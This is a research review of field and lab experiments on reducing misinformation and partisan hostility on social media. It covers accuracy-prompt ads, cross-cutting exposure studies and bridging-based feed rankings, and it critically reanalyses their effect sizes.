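Survey participants know they are being watched, but Lin and Pennycook (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, reported trials that delivered the prompts as advertisements on real platforms. Meta's researchers ran the Facebook trial in early 2023 with 33 million American users. Treated users saw about three prompts in three weeks, such as tips for thinking critically or a nine-second video, in place of ordinary advertisements. The researchers counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's software had flagged it.

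Among users who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the first prompt made them 2.6% less likely to share any in the following hour, with a margin of error from about 0.8% to 4.4%. For every 100 who would have shared some in that hour, about 97 still did. This group made up only 6.5% of participants, and the prompt had no detectable effect on the rest. Over the full three weeks, the researchers found no significant effect on anyone.

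An academic team ran the Twitter trials in 2021 and 2022. They targeted active users who had recently shared links to unreliable sites or conspiracy and protest material, aiming to show them about three prompts a day as video ads, drawn from a set of 50. Across three experiments with 75,763 users, those assigned to the prompts shared 3.7% less low-quality material. Only about 60% of them saw any of the ads, and the estimated reduction among those who did was 6.3%. The effect did not fade during the campaigns, which lasted 8 to 22 days, and was about the same for Democrats and Republicans.

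On both platforms, sharing of misinformation fell significantly more than sharing of other material, which did not fall significantly. This is the best field evidence that a message can reduce the sharing of false posts in particular without anyone identifying them first. It is not quite conclusive, because the prompts on Twitter did not significantly change the fraction of users' tweets that were low-quality. The prompts also had no significant effect in a fourth Twitter experiment, on 81,290 less active users who had not recently shared low-quality links. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, the estimated reduction was 0.8%, too small to distinguish from zero.

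Lin and Pennycook recommend aiming prompts at people who have recently shared misinformation, though they accept users may see this as discriminatory. They also argue that small reductions add up, because when one person shares less, their followers have less to reshare. The cascade example supports this for posts that spread slowly. If each post leads to 0.9 further shares, a 3.7% cut lowers that to about 0.867 and shrinks the expected cascade from 10 posts to about 7.5. This assumes everyone in the chain gets the prompt and responds to it, but most users in these trials did not respond at all.

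### How big is the effect, and how long does it last?

Survey experiments typically find that accuracy prompts reduce people's willingness to share false headlines by about 10%. One widely cited estimate is that the prompts improve "sharing discernment", the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines, by 72%. That percentage is so large because the gap starts out small. On a scale from 0 to 100, people in the underlying experiments averaged about 40 for true headlines and 34 for false ones, and the prompts lowered the average for false headlines to about 31.

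Porter, Wood and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical in *Shoves, nudges and combating misinformation*. They note that some attempts to replicate the results have failed or found smaller effects, and that nudges tend to have much smaller effects when governments adopt them than in academic studies. In their own experiment, an accuracy prompt did not reduce willingness to share false posts. A blunter message, which called misinformation a serious problem and urged readers to call out fake news, lowered that willingness by about 0.2 points on a six-point scale. But it also made people less willing to share true posts and harmless posts that nobody had fact-checked. Porter and colleagues suggest that such a message makes any sharing feel risky, so people share less of everything.

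Newer field evidence is also discouraging. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* reports two advertising campaigns on Twitter/X that targeted 967,640 users with either a control video or an "inoculation" video, which teaches viewers to recognise emotional manipulation. Viewers of the inoculation video did not share noticeably different material. The platform matched advertisements to users so loosely that the campaigns may have missed a real effect. The researchers could also get statistically significant results in opposite directions depending on whether they looked one hour, six hours or a day after the advertisement.

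That is a reason for caution about the Facebook trial, which found a positive effect over one hour but no significant effect over three weeks. The trial was far larger and used Meta's own records, so its one-hour finding is less likely to be noise. Lin and Pennycook think a single prompt probably doesn't work for much longer than one browsing session.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses an earlier YouTube experiment to forecast the effect of inoculation across Twitter. The forecast depends on the assumptions that the effect carries over to Twitter, lasts a month, and reduces sharing in proportion to the improvement in people's judgement. The X campaigns offer no support for the first or last assumption.

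### Friction that teaches

A prompt might do more if people learned from it. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023) tested this in a simulated network in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*. At each step, some users either write a new post or reshare one from their feed, usually an engaging one. Friction blocks a reshare with probability f. A user who has met friction before has learned from it with probability ℓ, and then chooses posts to reshare by quality rather than engagement.

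Friction without learning reduced the number of posts but left their average quality unchanged. At a friction level of f = 0.1, average quality rose by more than a third when users always learned, and by less when they learned only one time in ten. Raising f above 0.1 brought no further gain, and a lot of friction lowered quality, because users can't apply what they have learned if the system keeps stopping them from sharing.

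The first of these results follows from Jahn and colleagues' assumption that a post's quality is independent of how engaging it is, which meant that blocking reshares at random could not favour good posts. If false posts are more engaging, as some of the evidence suggests, friction alone should help a little. The learning result depends on whether real users would learn anything, which the simulation assumes. Jahn and colleagues proposed a field experiment in which users would sometimes have to pass a short quiz on the platform's rules before sharing or liking a post. Facebook's experience suggests that the quiz would have to hold people's attention well beyond the fifth attempt.

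## Does showing people opposing views help?

Friction changes how easily posts spread. Another proposal would change whose posts people see by showing them more from the other side, which is called cross-cutting exposure. Supporters hope this will supply facts that people's own side leaves out and make opponents seem less alien, as face-to-face contact between rival groups often does. Others worry that people who see an opposing argument will think up replies to it and end up more convinced of their own view, which psychologists call a backfire effect. Nguyen thinks this may happen in echo chambers.

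### A month of the other side's tweets

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested both ideas on Twitter. In October 2017 they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used the site at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random subset $11 to follow a bot that would retweet 24 messages a day for a month, without saying what the messages would be. The bot for Democrats retweeted conservative politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and nonprofit groups, and the bot for Republicans retweeted their liberal equivalents. Weekly paid quizzes checked whether people were reading the tweets.

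The researchers measured political views on a seven-point scale built from ten policy questions. Republicans offered the liberal bot became 0.12 points more conservative than Republicans who were not offered it, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Bail and colleagues also estimated a much larger shift, 0.60 points, for Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly, though only 53 did. This figure isn't separate evidence, because the method attributes the whole average effect to the people who complied, assuming the offer affected no one else. For example, 121 of the 316 Republicans who received the offer answered some of the questions correctly, and dividing the average effect of 0.12 by that share gives about 0.31, the paper's estimate for them. The estimates therefore grow with compliance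 largely because the same average effect is divided by a smaller share of people. They don't show that reading more of the tweets pushed people further.

The researchers could not identify what caused the shift. It might have come from seeing more political content of any kind, or from a reaction to the women and ethnic minorities whose messages the liberal bot retweeted.

### Subscriptions to opposing news outlets

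*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) reports an experiment on Facebook. In early 2018, the economist Ro'ee Levy recruited 37,494 American users and randomly offered some of them subscriptions to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and *The New York Times*, or four conservative ones, such as Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*. Participants subscribed by clicking Facebook's ordinary "Like Page" button and were not paid to do so. Of the people offered outlets from the other side, 48% accepted at least one, compared with 59% of those offered outlets from their own side.

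Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded what they saw on a computer. In the first two weeks, offering them opposing outlets added 31 posts from those outlets to a feed of more than 2,000. Visits to the outlets' websites still rose by 79%, from an average of 1.7 to about 3. People will apparently read the other side's news if they see it.

About two months later, 17,635 participants answered a final survey. People offered opposing outlets scored 0.03 standard deviations lower on an index of affective polarization than people offered like-minded ones. The gap between how warmly they rated the two parties on a 100-point scale was 0.58 points smaller, or 0.96 points smaller among those who subscribed. Political opinions did not change, and Levy found no strong effect on knowledge of the news. The largest change was in whether people found it difficult to see things from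 each party's point of view. Levy suggests that participants came to understand their opponents' reasons without adopting them.

The reduction in hostility is small, and its source is a little uncertain. People in the control group were more likely to finish the final survey, so the safest comparison is between the group offered opposing outlets and the group offered like-minded ones. Some of the 0.03 difference could come from like-minded outlets making people more hostile, although Levy's other comparisons indicate that most of it comes from opposing outlets making people less hostile.

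Levy also found that people who accepted opposing outlets saw fewer of their posts than people who accepted like-minded ones. To find out why, he split exposure into three parts:

**posts seen = subscriptions × the outlets' share of the feed per subscription × total posts seen**

The middle term, which depends on Facebook's ranking, explained more of the gap than people's reluctance to subscribe or their tendency to use Facebook less. The ranking also responds to what users click on, so this result does not mean Facebook deliberately filtered by ideology.

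### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

Levy calculated that a feed with equal amounts of news from each side would narrow the gap in warmth by 3.94 points. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, part of the academics' 2020 project with Meta, that roughly tests that forecast. For three months around the election, Facebook ranked everything from friends, pages and groups on a user's own political side lower in the feeds of a random half of the participants. Of all participants, 23,377 completed a survey after the election.

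| Share of posts seen | Usual feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Removing like-minded posts mostly made room for politically mixed sources. Participants also reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw.

Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable change in any of their eight main attitude outcomes, which included affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. They could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each outcome, and for affective polarization they could have detected an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations.

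Levy's forecast implies a much larger effect than that. In Nyhan's experiment, the other side's share of partisan posts, leaving out mixed sources, rose from about 28% to 44%. Levy's forecast of a 3.94-point drop in hostility was based on a 33-point rise in the equivalent share for news outlets, so a 16-point rise should have reduced hostility by about 1.9 points. With a standard deviation of about 23 points, that is 0.08 standard deviations, which Nyhan's experiment would very probably have detected. The two studies count different kinds of posts, and Levy's forecast has a wide margin of error, but Nyhan's result makes it hard to believe that a balanced feed would reduce hostility by nearly four points.

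### Why the results differ

The table compares the three experiments. A dash means that the main results do not cover the outcome.

| | Twitter bots, 2017 | Facebook subscriptions, 2018 | Facebook feeds, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who delivered the views | Mostly politicians, opinion leaders and campaign groups | News outlets | Friends, pages and groups |
| Did people choose them? | Paid to follow, without knowing the content | Free to accept or refuse | No, Facebook changed the ranking |
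| Policy opinions | Republicans moved 0.11 SD to the right | No change | No change |
| Gap in warmth between parties | – | 0.03 SD smaller | No change |
| Knowledge or false beliefs | – | No strong effect on knowledge | No change in belief in false claims |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Bail's experiment measured policy opinions, so "polarization" in its title refers to those rather than to feelings about the other party. A Republican can become more conservative on taxes without disliking Democrats any more, and Levy's participants warmed slightly to the other party without changing their minds on policy. But Bail's and Levy's findings on opinions do conflict, because Levy looked for a backlash among people offered the other side's outlets and did not find one.

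Differences in who the posts came from may explain that conflict. Levy thinks that an opposing politician or commentator is more likely to upset people than an opposing newspaper. Bail and colleagues similarly suggested that some of the reaction to their bots may have been against elites, who are more polarized than ordinary voters. But in Nyhan's experiment, many of the additional cross-cutting posts had nothing to do with politics. For a liberal user, a conservative cousin's holiday photographs count as cross-cutting. On average, participants saw about 16 more cross-cutting posts a day (27.9% of 255 views against 20.7% of 267). If 13.5% of those were political, as in the usual ranked feed, participants saw only about two more cross-cutting political posts a day.

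Levy's subscriptions also added roughly two posts a day on a computer, so quantity alone can't explain why his participants warmed to their opponents and Nyhan's did not. Levy's participants had chosen the outlets, and Nyhan's treatment ran through a bitter presidential election, when feelings about the parties may be particularly hard to shift.

Choice could matter because people who expect to be annoyed will decline. A conservative who can't stand MSNBC would refuse Levy's offer but might take $11 to follow a bot, so paid exposure could produce a backlash by reaching people who would otherwise avoid the material. A television experiment counts against the strongest version of this explanation. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN in September 2020. The 304 paid viewers received $15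 an hour and watched an average of 5.8 hours a week, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. According to the paper's title, they learned from CNN and their attitudes became more moderate. They were overwhelmingly Republican, like the group that moved to the right in Bail's study, so neither payment nor party is enough to cause a backlash.

*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) simulates contact between opposing camps. In the simulation, more contact reduces polarization if people tend to move towards the views they meet, and increases it if opposing views push them away. The researchers did not fit the model to data, so it shows how both results could occur but not which is more common. The Republicans in Bail's experiment are the main field evidence here that opposing views can push people away, and no other experiment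 in this section repeats that result.

### Laboratory versions of a mixed feed

In *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks*, a University of Rochester study, Proma, Baten and colleagues (2024) controlled which views 163 Americans saw during an hour-long online task. In each of five rounds, participants rated a statement about spending money on climate change from 0 to 6 and gave their reasons. They then read three other people's answers, could revise their own rating, and chose three people to follow. One group mostly saw answers from people with similar ratings. The other saw answers from one person they had chosen and two picked at random.

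The random group changed their ratings 27% of the time and the other group 23%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both groups moved about equally far towards the answers they read. The random group followed a slightly wider range of people, whose ratings were on average 1.55 points from their own, compared with 1.20 in the other group. Some of that difference comes from the study design, because the other group had almost nobody different to choose. When the random group had a real choice, they still preferred people like themselves, as the people they passed over were 2.10 points away.

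When the University of Rochester announced the published version in February 2026, it made stronger claims than the preprint. Its article, *Your social media feed is built to agree with you*, quotes Proma saying that with more randomness, users "become more open to differing views". The preprint's results support this for whom people follow, but not for whether they change their minds. The task also lacked much of what makes online politics unpleasant, since participants were anonymous and couldn't argue with each other.

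Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closer to a real platform by building an imitation of YouTube for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Their four experiments involved 8,883 people and covered gun control and the minimum wage. In the three that tested filter bubbles, participants watched an assigned video and then chose more, up to five videos in all. Some saw recommendations split evenly between the two sides. Others saw three recommendations that agreed with the video they had just watched for every one that opposed it.

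The mix changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The assigned first video did affect political moderates, so the experiment could detect some kinds of influence. But people watched for only 15 to 30 minutes, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of years of use. Liu and colleagues also describe a longer experiment by Muhammad Haroon's team on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news without detectably changing their attitudes.

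### Hostility and false beliefs

Seeing opposing views in a feed seems to reduce hostility a little at best. Levy's half-point reduction is the most favourable result from a real platform, and the much larger change to Facebook feeds in 2020 had no measurable effect. Conversation may work better than reading. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a research review, describes findings that affective polarization falls after people interact in mixed groups and rises after they interact with like-minded people.

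One reason for the weak effect is that an opponent's post might be a patient explanation or an insult, and showing people more of both may achieve nothing on balance. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) makes this argument for targeting hostile posts directly, and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested feeds that added selected material, such as news or posts that challenge political stereotypes. Removing the angriest voices may also do more than adding opposing ones. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports that when X users were given an incentive to unfollow such influencers, their feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% relative to a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. Nyhan's treatment would have diluted any such effect because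 it demoted every like-minded source, including friends who never mention politics.

The case that opposing views correct false beliefs on social media is even weaker. The altered feeds in Nyhan's study cut posts from sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation from about two a day to 1.4, and participants' beliefs about false claims did not change. An opposing post also corrects a false claim only if it addresses that claim, and it may contain false claims itself.

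The Fox News experiment shows that people can learn from opposing news. *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Picot's interview with Broockman and Kalla, describes their evidence that networks leave out information that would hurt their own side. Viewers who switch channels can therefore learn facts they had not come across, which is what Nguyen would expect of people in a bubble. But this learning took almost six hours of television a week, and Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media has power partly because its audience doesn't want to watch alternatives. A feed that adds a couple of opposing headlines a day provides far less information, and users can scroll past them.

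## Can a feed be ranked for common ground or accuracy instead?

Feeds that add posts from the other side usually select them by source, whatever their tone. Bridging-based ranking instead promotes posts that people on both sides approve of. Researchers can now test this without a platform's cooperation, using a browser extension that reorders a real feed on the user's own computer.

### What bridging-based ranking rewards

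Ovadya's *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022) proposed ranking for common ground as a counterweight to engagement-based ranking. He argues that politicians, journalists and entertainers need attention and will supply conflict if that gets it. A bridging system would direct attention to posts that draw positive reactions from a diverse audience, even on divisive subjects.

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, describe the goal as more understanding and trust across divides, which doesn't require people to agree. One signal they suggest is "diverse approval", meaning that people who usually disagree both approve of a post. A simple way to score it is

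**bridging score = the lower of the two sides' approval rates**

Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives see two posts about immigration. One gets likes from 80 liberals and 5 conservatives, the other from 40 liberals and 35 conservatives. Ranking by total likes puts the liberal favourite on top, 85 to 75. Ranking by a bridging score, here the lower of the two groups' like rates, puts the other post on top, 35% to 5%. A bridging feed gives a user's opponents some influence over what the user sees, unlike a feed ranked by what each user says they want.

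A puppy video that 90 people on each side like would rank above both posts. Ovadya and Thorburn worry that a feed of puppies might score very well without improving political debate. One way around this is to rank political posts only against other political posts.

Platforms could also survey a few users about how recent posts made them feel about the other party, then train a model to predict everyone else's answers. Or software could scan posts for contempt or dehumanizing language. Reactions are a useful signal in any language, and Ovadya thinks ranking often does the most harm in places whose languages software handles poorly. He also saw signs that Facebook had experimented with promoting comments that a diverse audience liked. But only the platforms have everyone's reactions, so outsiders mostly have to judge the text, which language models have made practical for millions of posts.

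### Reordering X from inside the browser

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds on computers during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The extension intercepted each batch of posts before it appeared, sent the text to the researchers' server for scoring, and then displayed the posts in a new order. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

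A language model checked each political post for eight features: hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to bipartisan cooperation, distrust of other people, a wish to keep opponents at a distance, and biased judgement of political facts. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of participants' feeds and about a third of the political posts in them.

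The 1,256 people who finished the study were American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and already saw some political posts. The extension left their feeds alone for three days, then changed some feeds for the next seven. In an experiment with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a random group, who saw 91% fewer such posts than the control group. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, which raised exposure to hostile posts by 23%.

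At the end, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17. They are more convincing together than separately, because if the changes had no effect, two results this large, both in the predicted direction, would occur by chance in about one in 3,000 experiments.

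The estimates are imprecise, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts shifted feelings by about as much as increasing their number by a quarter, which is surprising if each post has a similar effect. The added posts may have been more provoking than the usual ones, or one of the estimates may be fairly inaccurate.

In surveys inside the feed, seeing fewer hostile posts lowered anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, and seeing more raised them by similar amounts. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party the day after the experiment ended, so the shift in warmth might also fade.

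Likes, reposts and time spent on X did not change significantly. This is only mildly reassuring for a platform, because people shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, against 0.74% in the control group, and the study was too small to tell a real fall of that size from noise.

### Five rankings on three platforms

A larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested several designs at once. Jonathan Stray and colleagues invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms, and a panel of academics judged the entries. The organisers used a browser extension to test three of the entries and two rankings of their own on the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 Americans from September 2024 to February 2025. A randomly chosen group kept the platforms' usual feeds. Everyone's posts went through the same server with the same delay, so the delay could not cause a difference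 between groups.

The Uprank Bridging ranking reordered posts and comments without adding or removing any. It used software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also helped pay for this part of the experiment. The software estimates how strongly a text shows reasoning, personal experience, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity, and the ranking averaged the six scores.

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same average but subtracted points for bad qualities:

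**score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity**

Manipulation here covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and treating people as outsiders. Toxicity covers insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Suppose a moving but furious story about a hospital bill scores 0.5 for bridging, 0.4 for manipulation and 0.4 for toxicity, while a calm explanation of the insurance rules scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0. Uprank Bridging puts the story first. With the penalties for manipulation and toxicity, the story falls to 0.1 and the explanation to 0.35, so the explanation comes first.

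Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of each feed with posts that might surprise partisans. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified these posts using examples such as Texas producing more solar power than California or a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for Black Americans. The ranking also used participants' answers about nine political issues to find posts in which a source they usually agreed with took a view they didn't share, or a source they usually disagreed with took a view they did share. Filters removed outrage bait and conspiracy theories.

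Diverse Approval was the closest to Ovadya's original proposal. It replaced posts about political or social issues with others that a language model expected both parties to value. The model guessed how an average Republican and an average Democrat would rate each post from 1 to 5, and the lower rating became the score. A post with ratings of 5 and 2 failed, while one with 3 and 4 passed. The team did not systematically check these guesses against real people's opinions.

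Add News filled up to 15% of a person's feed with posts from 95 news outlets that two rating services considered reliable. Half of the posts came from moderate outlets and a quarter each from left-leaning and right-leaning ones, and the ranking matched them to subjects the person had already been seeing. Add News came closest to ranking for accuracy, although it relied on ratings of outlets, not of individual claims.

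### Small gains, with a cost

Stray and colleagues had planned to combine all five rankings in their main analysis. Together, the rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the usual feeds. The polarization index combined warmth towards each party with how comfortable people were having friends in it. The gap in warmth between the parties averaged about 40 points and narrowed by 1.5 points.

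The table gives the effects of each ranking, with polarization and user experience in standard deviations and time in minutes per day. Results in bold are significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | User experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
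| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

The rise in time on X is the most surprising result, because one would expect the platform's own ranking to hold attention best, but the reported average is probably too high. The time figures in the bottom row nearly match the team's separate estimates for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone, which suggests that they leave out the other three rankings. A simple average of all five rows gives +0.13 minutes (about eight seconds) a day on X, −0.29 on Facebook and −0.12 on Reddit. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, out of roughly three minutes.

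User experience worsened slightly. The survey asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them badly, or seen content they thought was bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often upsetting, that people may dislike having their assumptions contradicted, and that the added posts came from accounts they did not follow.

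The rankings did not improve people's knowledge of the news, even when they added news to the feed. In each survey, participants judged whether five recent headlines were true, some of which the researchers had altered. The estimated effect of Add News was slightly negative, at −0.089 standard deviations, and its margin of error rules out all but a very small improvement. Across all the rankings, scores among people who did not lean Democratic fell by a statistically significant 0.147. This is one of many subgroup results and could be due to chance, but a platform that adopted such a ranking should check for a similar drop. The test covered major news events, so it shows little about whether people would believe a rumour on a friend's page.

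The rankings also had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

### How solid is the polarization result?

Combining the rankings gave the experiment enough people to detect a small average effect, but it is little help in choosing a design. Each ranking's estimate has a margin of error of about 0.035 standard deviations, so the gap between Add News (−0.044) and Diverse Approval (−0.011) could easily be chance. Adding penalties for toxic posts seemed to help, but the two versions of Uprank Bridging did not differ significantly. Still, the ranking closest to Ovadya's proposal had the smallest effect, which is discouraging for the proposal.

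The combined result isn't very secure. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.050 to −0.004, and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for the ten main outcomes tested, though the decline in user experience would. The 1.5-point change in warmth falls just short of significance at the 5% level. In the combined result's favour, all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and its size is close to the 0.03 standard deviations in Levy's Facebook experiment.

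Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the last survey in January 2025. Treated and untreated people left at about the same rate, so the comparison between them is probably fair. How well the result applies to everyone else is less clear, because recruiters approached more than 250,000 people, and those who stayed were willing to let researchers alter their feeds for months for a few dollars. About 62% were Democrats or leaned that way.

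People also had the new feeds for less than the six months the experiment lasted. Uprank Bridging and its toxicity-reducing version started in early September. The other rankings started in October and did not reach Facebook until October 21. By the January survey, people had used their new feeds for roughly three to four months. The estimate also draws on a survey just before the November election, when some people had used them for only a few weeks.

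The extension worked only in Chrome on a computer. It recorded about eight and a half minutes a day across the three platforms, but half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, so most of what they saw, presumably on their phones, was the ordinary feed. Stray and colleagues reasonably conclude that changing every feed would have a larger effect. But it seems a little unlikely that altering so few minutes changed how people felt about a political party, which makes a chance finding more plausible. Piccardi's participants were told to use X only through the web and had it open for about 44 minutes a day on average, so their results depend less on this kind of guesswork.

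The effect may also depend on prior use of X. Among participants who had not used X in the weeks before the experiment, the reduction was 0.015 and not significant. But excluding only those who had used it for more than five minutes a week left the estimate at 0.027, so there is no clear pattern.

None of this contradicts the 2020 Facebook experiments. The chronological-feed study had a margin of error of about 0.03 standard deviations, so it could not have reliably detected an effect of 0.027.

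### Compared with a one-off exercise

Researchers have tried many ways of reducing partisan hostility directly, mostly in a single session. A 2025 meta-analysis (a study that combines earlier results) by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, which Stray and colleagues cite, put the average effect at 5.4 points on the 100-point scale. That is more than three times the 1.5 points from the altered feeds and more than twice the effect Piccardi found. Piccardi's figure isn't quite comparable, because it measures only warmth towards the other party, not the gap between the parties.

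The meta-analysis also raised serious doubts about whether the effects of single sessions last and whether anyone could deliver them to a whole population. A platform, by contrast, can change its feed for everyone at once and leave the change in place. For single sessions to shift the average across a platform by 1.5 points, 28% of users would have to complete one (1.5 ÷ 5.4), and the effect would have to last.

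Stray and colleagues compare their result to about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States, at 0.6 points a year, and Piccardi and colleagues compare theirs to about three years. These comparisons make small effects easier to grasp but can mislead. Stray's team thinks users had largely adjusted to the new feeds by the end of the study. If so, ten years of the new rankings would still narrow the gap by about 1.5 points, while other causes of polarization continued.

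### Ranking for accuracy

Agreement is a poor goal for questions of fact, because people could all converge on the wrong answer about, say, how far the sea will rise. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) therefore compares bridging with "intelligence-based ranking", which tries to make a group's beliefs more accurate. The numbers below come from this version, not the later one presented under the same title at the CHI conference in 2026.

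About 500 Americans first voted on 72 short arguments, 12 on each of six topics, marking each one up or down or passing. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. About 1,000 other people then gave their view of each topic from 0 to 100, read three of the arguments, and gave their view again.

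The researchers chose those three arguments in one of five ways. Some people saw a random selection, and others saw the arguments with the most votes of any kind. A personalized engagement feed showed the arguments that the reader's own political side had upvoted most. The bridging feed showed the arguments with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes. The intelligence-based feed showed arguments that the other side had upvoted and the reader's own side had tended to skip, in the hope of surfacing inconvenient facts.

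To compare the feeds, Burton and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each and measured how much the group's views had changed. For opinions, they looked at whether the views had moved closer together. For forecasts, they waited to see what happened and calculated how far off the group's average was:

**error = (outcome − average forecast)²**

The outcome is 100 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a group's average forecast for something that never happened falls from 60 to 50, its squared error falls from 3,600 to 2,500. The table gives the chance that a group with the bridging or intelligence-based feed improved more than a group with the feed listed on the left, so 50% means no difference.

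| Compared with | Bridging, agreement | Intelligence-based, group's accuracy | Intelligence-based, individuals' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Most votes of any kind | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Most upvotes from own side | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

Bridging produced more agreement than the personalized engagement feed but less than a random selection. One reason may be that the researchers defined bridging by how evenly upvotes were split between the two sides, which ignores how popular a post is. An argument with ten upvotes from each side would therefore rank above one with 150 from one side and 120 from the other. The lower-of-two-sides rule would reverse that order.

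The intelligence-based feed made forecasts more accurate than most of the alternatives did. However, the feed that showed the arguments with the most votes of any kind led to clearly more accurate forecasts, even though readers found it the least civil and most emotional of the five. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* quotes Burton saying that the intelligence algorithm beat random and engagement-based ranking, but in the 2024 figures, the only kind of engagement ranking it beat was the personalized one.

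The finding most relevant to current platforms is that readers of the personalized feed gave it the most upvotes and rated its posts the most insightful, but ended up further apart and less accurate than readers of any other feed. So people's approval of a feed is a poor guide to whether it informs them.

Three forecasts are weak evidence for a general claim about accuracy. Two of the three events didn't happen, so a feed that made readers more doubtful of everything would have appeared to improve their accuracy. The thousands of groups don't solve this problem, because the researchers drew them all from the same few hundred people per feed. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* acknowledges that the effects varied a lot by topic and that neither alternative was best in every case. Lorenz-Spreen describes the experiment as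 a starting point and its rankings as highly simplified. Readers saw 18 arguments in one sitting, and the researchers didn't test their views again later.

### Who chooses the values?

A designer who ranks posts for common ground has to decide which political speech deserves less attention. The formula behind Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic penalizes moral outrage, so an angry and accurate account of police brutality would rank below an equally accurate one that expresses no outrage. Piccardi's eight features include opposition to bipartisan cooperation, but many voters elect politicians because they promise not to compromise.

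Ovadya and Thorburn set out several objections to their own proposal. Some people think nobody should try to build bridges to groups that reject others' human rights. Fierce conflict has sometimes driven social change, and a calmer feed might have slowed that change. Left and right can also share a prejudice against a minority, and posts expressing it might then score well for bridging. They also cite a study in which one intervention reduced hostility between the parties but increased support for partisan violence, so designers may have to choose which of the two to reduce.

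Ovadya replies that no ranking is neutral. A chronological feed rewards the people who post most, and engagement-based ranking rewards those who start fights. Whoever keeps the present system is also choosing values, just less openly. Stray and colleagues say they aim to make conflict constructive, not to end it or enforce consensus. They judged their feeds by measures of hostility, empathy and support for violence that earlier researchers had developed. Piccardi and colleagues point out that their changes affected Democrats and Republicans alike.

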